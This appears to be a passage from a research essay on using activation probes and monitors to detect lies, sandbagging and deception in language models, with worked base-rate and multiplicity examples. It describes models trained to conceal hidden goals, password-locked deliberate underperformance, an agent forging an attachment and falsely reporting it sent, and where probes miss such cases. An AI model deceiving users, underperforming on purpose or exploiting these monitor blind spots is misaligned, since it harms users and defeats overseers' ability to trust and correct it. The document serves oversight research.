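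In one test, two models both denied having the same hidden goal. One had the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the axial probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

If the words are the same, no reader, however capable, could do this from the transcript, so the probe must be using something that differs inside the models. But one model went through training that the other didn't, which changed its weights and so its activations on almost any text. A probe that only detected which model the activations came from could therefore have produced the same result. This is less likely given that the probe's training labels came from transcripts and never rewarded it for telling these models apart, but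 it's still possible, because the extra training could have shifted every activation in a direction that the probe scores as lying.

Comparisons within a single model do rule it out as a general explanation. The researchers used eight models with hidden behaviours, seven of them from AISI, and compared each one's lies about its own behaviour with its honest denials of behaviours it didn't have. A probe that recognised only the model would do no better than chance here:

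| Hidden behaviour | AUROC of the axial probe | Share of lies caught when flagging at most 2% of honest denials |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a particular cloud provider | 1.00 | 94% |
| Discouraging harm to animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Overpraising Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assuming that the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
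| Assuming that the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Failing at mathematics on purpose | 0.63 | 5% |

Most of the AUROCs are well above chance, but at a strict threshold the probe missed more than half the lies from six of the eight models. The headline figures are close to the best case. The chance that a flagged reply is a lie also depends on how common lies are among the replies.

These comparisons have their own weakness, because the model's lies and its truthful answers are responses to different questions. A model trained to recommend a cloud provider lies when asked about cloud providers and tells the truth when asked about animals. The probe might only be detecting the topic of the model's extra training.

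The design of the cloud-provider model helps to exclude this. The model recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs when a line in its instructions marks the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves like the original model when the line marks the user as being on the free tier. In both cases it denies having the goal of recommending Bird Labs. The probe flagged 94% of the denials in the enterprise setting, where they are lies, and 2% in the free setting, where they are true. The model's weights and the subject are the same in both settings, so neither can explain the difference.

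The topic may still contribute to the score. Even under the free setting, denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than denials about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. The control also doesn't show whether the probe responds to the false statement or to concealment, because a question about Bird Labs under the enterprise setting concerns a goal the model was trained to conceal. A good test would be to score the model's confession when a user supplies the password that makes it reveal the goal. A falsehood detector should give the confession a low score, while a detector of sensitive subjects might not.

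The researchers suggest that the model that fails at mathematics may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one, in which case the low AUROC would be correct. As evidence, they note that an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also found these lies the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.80. But they had kept only denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal. In one example, the model wrote that it was trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English and must not reveal this. Claiming that the model doesn't believe this would require clearer criteria for belief.

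Part of the answer may be that the researchers removed this reasoning before computing the activations, so the model no longer had it in context when the probe was applied. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the transcript then shows the deliberately bad mathematics, which makes these lies much more similar to the ones in the probe's training data.

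The probes also reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks of AI agents with secret side tasks. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

### What the model's own answers give away

A probe could detect lies and still add little to what the model's outputs already show. After a denial, the researchers asked each of the eight models "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Even a model that was going to answer "Yes" might have given "No" a slightly higher probability after a lie than after an honest reply. This comparison had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe. For the two models that made assumptions about the user's gender, it did much better, at 96% and 97%.

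Other recent studies reach similar conclusions about errors. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small Qwen models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly, while a probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was in the output probabilities. The model compares its scores for the two possible answers:

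*margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"*

The model answers yes when the margin is above zero. The margin was always above zero, so the model always answered yes. However, the margin was generally larger for valid conclusions, and using it as a detector gave an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to its activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

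*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used the model's outputs. On a task where the outputs were nearly sufficient, the AUROC rose by 0.0016 for one model and 0.0040 for another. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.029 and 0.060. The activations improved detection, but most of the useful information was already available from the outputs.

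Some of what probes detect may not be specific to the model. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe detected a model's failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, while the model's own estimate of whether it was right reached 0.72 to 0.84. How often five other models failed on the same question predicted failure better than either, at 0.86 to 0.93. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) likewise found that on standard tests, a probe on a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than a probe on another model's. Both results suggest that such probes mostly detect hard questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) finds that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, so some false answers produce activations much like those of true ones.

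These studies of errors don't contradict the results on lies, because a lying model has a belief that differs from its statement, while an honestly mistaken model has no correct belief for a probe to find. Question difficulty can't explain the Bird Labs result, because only the customer's tier changed. In both lines of work, the output probabilities often reveal about as much as a probe does.

Villuri and colleagues suggest that knowledge concealed by a model's outputs can be recognised when a probe does well but comparing output probabilities does no better than chance. The political censorship test in *Telling FIBS* comes closest to this pattern. The researchers asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects and had another model judge the answers. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an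 AUROC of at least 0.98. Across the Qwen3.5 family, output probabilities separated them with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.96, which is well above chance but leaves room for a probe to do better.

Even here it is uncertain what the score measures. The judge assessed whether an answer was false, so the labels alone don't distinguish deception from error. The researchers used only the clearest cases and left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers came from between two and 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could have gained some of its accuracy by detecting which question was asked.

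## Acting on the reading for a single case

The monitor has flagged the refund reply, which scored 1.6, and someone at the company has to decide whether the model deceived the customer. Suppose the monitor is as good as the probe in *Telling FIBS* that caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest denials. The probability that the flagged reply is deceptive also depends on how rare deception is, so it could be below 94%.

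### How many flags are correct

If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 replies include 100 deceptive ones, and the monitor flags 94 of them. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 honest replies, or 2,997. Only 94 of its 3,091 flags, about 3%, are correct.

The same calculation works with odds:

*odds after a flag = odds before it × (recall / false-positive rate)*

Recall is the share of deceptive replies that the monitor catches. The odds start at 1 to 999, and the flag multiplies them by 0.94/0.03, or about 31. That is a lot of information, but an honest reply is still far more likely than a deceptive one. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of deception:

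| Deceptive replies | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

The rate of deception can differ greatly between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, and put them under pressure, for instance with a notice threatening their future eligibility. An automated auditor then compared what each model told the user with the record of what it had done. It classed 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. If a monitor again caught 94% of deceptive runs and flagged 3% of honest ones, 91% of its flags on Gemini 3.1 Pro would be correct, 36% on GPT-6 Astra and none on Claude Opus 5. The researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models to deceive, so deception is probably rarer in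 ordinary use.

The company could raise the threshold. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive and the monitor still catches 94% of them, nine flags in ten will be correct only if it flags no more than about one honest reply in 9,600. Showing that a monitor is this accurate requires testing it on a great many honest replies. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. According to the paper, even a monitor with no false alarms on all of them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were malicious and the monitor caught 94% of those, fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

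The 94% may also be too optimistic for the deception that matters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models, in a test that included both spontaneous deception and replies from models instructed to deceive. The detector separated the instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished the spontaneous deception. If a monitor flags spontaneous deception hardly more often than honesty, a flag barely changes the odds that a reply is spontaneously deceptive.

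### An excellent ranking that misses deceptions

In one AgentDecept task, a user asked an agent to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect explicit false claims of this sort. On real runs by Gemini models, its AUROC was 0.979. They then set thresholds to allow different false-positive rates:

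| False-positive rate | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

A probe that ranks runs almost perfectly still misses more than two fifths of the deceptive ones at a 2% false-positive rate, and four fifths at 1%. A second detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% rate.

These percentages are rough because the test contained only 37 runs with explicit false claims. The measured recall was 56.8%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 71%. Recall was measured per run, while the false-positive rate was measured per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns across the nine models, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is probably higher than 2%.

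Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The result shows that a second model's activations can reveal a false report when the evidence is in the transcript, but this method can't detect information that Gemini represented internally and the transcript leaves out.

### When equally good probes disagree

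These error rates describe one fixed monitor. The company could know them exactly and still not know whether an equally good probe would have flagged the refund reply. In the earlier example, a different set of weights fitted all the labelled replies just as well but gave this one 0.4, well below the threshold, instead of 1.6.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, propose two ways to measure how much depends on the choice. They start with a baseline classifier *h₀* and consider every classifier *h* whose error rate is at most a small margin higher. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one of these near-best classifiers contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single one contradicts it. For *n* cases,

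*ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]*

*discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]*

The square bracket is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy because, for ambiguity, the contradicting decision can come from a different classifier in each case.

Suppose the company tests four probes on ten replies that people have labelled:

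| Reply | Label | Baseline | Probe B | Probe C | Probe D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceptive | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | Deceptive | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Deceptive | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| 4 | Deceptive | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | Honest | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| 6 | Honest | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | Honest | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| 8, 9 and 10 | Honest | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

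Every probe catches two of the four deceptions and flags one of the six honest replies, so their error rates can't be used to choose between them. Probes B and C each differ from the baseline on two of the ten replies, and probe D differs on four, so the discrepancy is 40%. At least one probe differs from the baseline on each of replies 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so the ambiguity is 50%.

Reply 4 shows why disagreement and error need separate measurements. All four probes wrongly pass it, so a company that checked only for disagreement would miss the error.

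Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the margin. If the baseline is wrong on 3% of replies and the margin is 1%, no near-best probe can disagree with it on more than 7%. This bound holds only for the replies used to measure the error rates. In Jayabahu's game, two probes that were perfect on ally trials ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

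On real data the disagreement can be large. Marx and colleagues studied records that journalists had collected to examine COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The best linear classifier was wrong about a third of the time. Among classifiers at most one percentage point worse, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. When the researchers trained 1,100 classifiers by varying ordinary settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of only 10%. A company that trains a few dozen probes and finds that they mostly agree has therefore found only a lower limit on the disagreement. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that an exact search is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers have to use a sample.

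To check a single case, Marx and colleagues look for the most accurate classifier that contradicts the baseline on that case, then measure how much less accurate it is than the baseline. If the difference is almost zero, the decision depends on which classifier someone happened to choose.

This check is too easy to fail if it allows every possible linear probe. A probe on 4,096 activations has far more weights than there are labels in a set of 350 replies, so some set of weights will nearly always fit every label and give whichever decision on the refund reply an analyst wants. The company would have to compare only probes that a sensible training method could produce, and the ambiguity it finds will depend partly on which methods it counts as sensible.

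Equally accurate models can agree on most cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. They built 78 near-best scoring rules and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The rules put very different weights on the same facts, yet two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

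Singh and Castillo suggest that the rules may agree partly because they all had to meet extra requirements, such as that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score. A wider search might also find near-best rules that contradict these 78. But it matters more for monitoring that the rules could agree and still be wrong. Singh and Castillo's starting rules misclassified 35% of people. When two rules disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement over 9% of people accounts for an average of only 4.5 percentage points of each rule's error rate. If the 78 rules were about as accurate as the starting ones, they made most of their mistakes on the same people.

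### How determinate a score should be

Psychometricians have standards for a related quantity, the determinacy of a factor score. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* treats 50% as the minimum and 80% or 90% as more reasonable. The minimum correlation, 2*ρ²* − 1, shows what these standards allow:

| Determinacy | Minimum correlation | Pairs that two valid sets can put in opposite orders | Margin needed above a cut-off |
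|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 1.16 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 30% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.52 |

The last two columns assume normal distributions. The margin, in standard deviations of the latent variable, is how far a predicted score must be above a cut-off for there to be a 95% chance that the latent score is above it too.

Even at 90%, a pupil whose predicted score is 0.4 above the pass mark has not clearly passed. These standards may be good enough for research comparing groups, but they leave considerable doubt about many individuals.

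A company can't directly calculate which row its probe belongs in, because the formula for determinacy uses loadings from a factor model that someone has fitted to the data and checked, whereas a probe has weights fitted to labels. Calculating how well the probe's scores predict those labels would measure only its agreement with them.

Fitting a factor model to the activations would produce loadings and a determinacy, but possibly for the wrong factor. The same paper shows that if two groups differ by the same amount on every observed variable, a one-factor model can't separate the group difference from the factor the analyst wants. With ten variables that each have a loading of 0.6, adding a moderate group difference raises the determinacy from 85% to 88%. If the company's deceptive examples came from one source and its honest examples from another, a difference between the sources could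 likewise make the score look more determinate while making it a worse measure of deception.

### A correct reading that nobody trusted

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have tested what investigators do with probe readings when they don't know which models are deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to perform below their ability on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, although the red team gave Baobab and Maple odd habits to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 hours of work to find the underperformers, using transcripts, prompts and deception probes.

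The probes gave a correct signal on Cedar. Its scores were clearly raised on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the researchers supplied the password. The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when the password had unlocked it. They also gave false alarms on Baobab, whose odd habits included double negatives. Maple's scores looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

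The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. It estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was underperforming and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy, while estimating a chance above 90% for each of the three harmless models. Following the probe on Cedar would have prevented the worst mistake, which was recommending Cedar for deployment.

At the time, the team had no good way of knowing that the high scores on Cedar meant something and the high scores on Baobab did not, so we can't conclude that it should simply have believed its probes. It did have one useful check, which was to instruct each model to underperform and see whether the deception score rose. The score did not rise on Oak, so the team rightly ignored that probe. A probe that passed this check might still have been responding to the instruction rather than to underperformance.

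The contest involved one blue team and few models, so we can't use it to estimate how often probes fail. The rules also rewarded extreme answers, which probably led the team to overstate its confidence. But the investigators had an easier task than the company does with the refund reply, because they could combine readings from many answers by the same model.

### What each use requires

No published standard appears to say how determinate a monitor's score must be for each use. The cost of a wrong reading suggests an order, from the least demanding use to the most:

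| Use | Cost of a wrong reading | What the score has to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Following an average over many replies | A false trend | Little about any one reply, provided that nothing else shifts the average |
| Choosing replies for people to check | A wasted check or a missed deception | A better order than chance |
| Blocking automatically | An interrupted customer or a successful attack | Which side of the threshold each case is on |
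| Finding that a model intended harm | A wrong verdict and whatever follows from it | Almost all of a quantity that researchers have shown to be intention |

Averaging many readings largely cancels their random errors, but not a nuisance that affects them all. When determinacy is low, a score's correlation with anything outside the model, including the date, is also poorly determined. Suppose deception doubles from one reply in 1,000 to two. With 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, the share of replies flagged rises only from 3.09% to 3.18%. If deception instead stayed at one in 1,000 but the model began to write slightly more honest but unwelcome refusals, raising the false-positive rate to 3.1%, the flagged share would rise to 3.19%, so the company would see almost the same trend in both cases.

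The monitor works best for choosing which replies people should review. Reviewers who read all 100,000 replies would find one deception per 1,000. If they read only the 3,091 flagged replies, they would find one per 33 and catch 94 of the 100 deceptions. Flags are right only 3% of the time, so they can't serve as verdicts. A determinacy near 50% might be enough for choosing what to review, because a person makes the final decision. Reviewers should also read some replies that the monitor passed, or they will never learn about cases like reply 4.

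Blocking is harder because no one checks the decision first. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a model from their company Reflection AI, to stop people using it for cyberattacks. They set the probe's threshold by the share of harmless sessions it flagged, because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. At their looser setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, which they had chosen to be difficult to classify. It flagged 0.56% of the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for Gemini's monitors, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

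Both monitors have the advantage that people can define their targets in a written policy. Even so, the language model that applied Reflection AI's policy left a passage unlabelled when different interpretations of the policy gave different answers. The accuracy figures exclude these passages, which are probably the ones where a definite reading would be hardest to get.

At present, a probe reading can justify investigating what a model intended, but it can't be the main evidence for a conclusion about that intent. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods couldn't show that a model intended harm, because lying and having a harmful aim are separate properties. A low score can't clear a model either. *Telling FIBS* warns that if a model misbehaves only when it has adopted a malicious persona, a probe may find nothing while that persona is inactive.

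### Averaging, abstaining and looking elsewhere

If one probe is unreliable, the company could average several. This helps to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. If the errors of *m* probes have the same variance *v*, and any two have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average error is

*v × (r + (1 − r)/m)*

With *r* at 0.5, averaging ten probes reduces the variance to 0.55*v*, and adding more can never bring it below 0.5*v*. In the example with ten replies, flagging any reply that at least two probes flag would catch three of the four deceptions, missing reply 4, with one false alarm. That is better than any single probe. Averaging Klein's nine restaurant probes would not have helped much, because they all moved in the same direction when the opinion of the food changed.

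A company would learn more by comparing probes trained on different kinds of deception or different wordings than by comparing probes that differ only in their random starting points. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best start instead of a typical one usually lowered the error measure by about 0.003, while replacing a simple linear probe with the best design lowered it by 0.039. Averaging over random starts therefore mostly deals with a small source of error.

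The company could also change how many probes must agree. Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of their 78 rules assigns, so that doubt favours the person. This balanced errors better than averaging the rules or picking one at random. Compared with their starting rules, it cut false alarms from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A monitor could likewise act only when every probe flags a reply. In the example, that would catch only reply 1, with no false alarms. Acting when any probe flags a reply would catch three deceptions but also flag three honest replies. Requiring agreement makes sense before blocking a customer, while a single flag may be enough for someone to read the reply.

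Another option is to make no automatic decision when the probes disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the abstention rate then equals the ambiguity. The company would have to send half of the ten replies to a person, and in the COMPAS data the rate would be 44%. This acknowledges the uncertainty but requires a lot of human review. It also doesn't help when every probe makes the same mistake, because the monitor would still decide automatically.

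Evidence from outside the probes can correct mistakes that the probes share. Suppose the logs show that the model had just opened a policy allowing the refund, and that this is 50 times as common among deceptive flagged replies as among honest ones. The chance that the reply is deceptive then rises from 3% to about 61%. A flag from a second monitor with the same error rates would raise it to about 50%, but only if the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated, which is unlikely if they learned from similar examples. A company also needs fresh evidence after each round of training because, as Jayabahu notes, training pressure can change what a probe measures even when nobody trains the model against the probe.

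Outside evidence also exposed Cedar. In the second phase of the contest, the blue team could retrain the models, and it gave Cedar one correct worked example from each of several tests. Cedar's results improved so much that the team raised its estimate from 25% to 96%. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and the team still judged only two of the five models correctly, but the method tested the suspicion directly by checking whether the model could do better than it had.

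To check the refund reply, the company can read its own policy, look up what information the model was given, and ask the question again without the reason to refuse. These checks could establish that the statement was false and that the model had the correct information. They would be much weaker evidence of why the model made the false statement.
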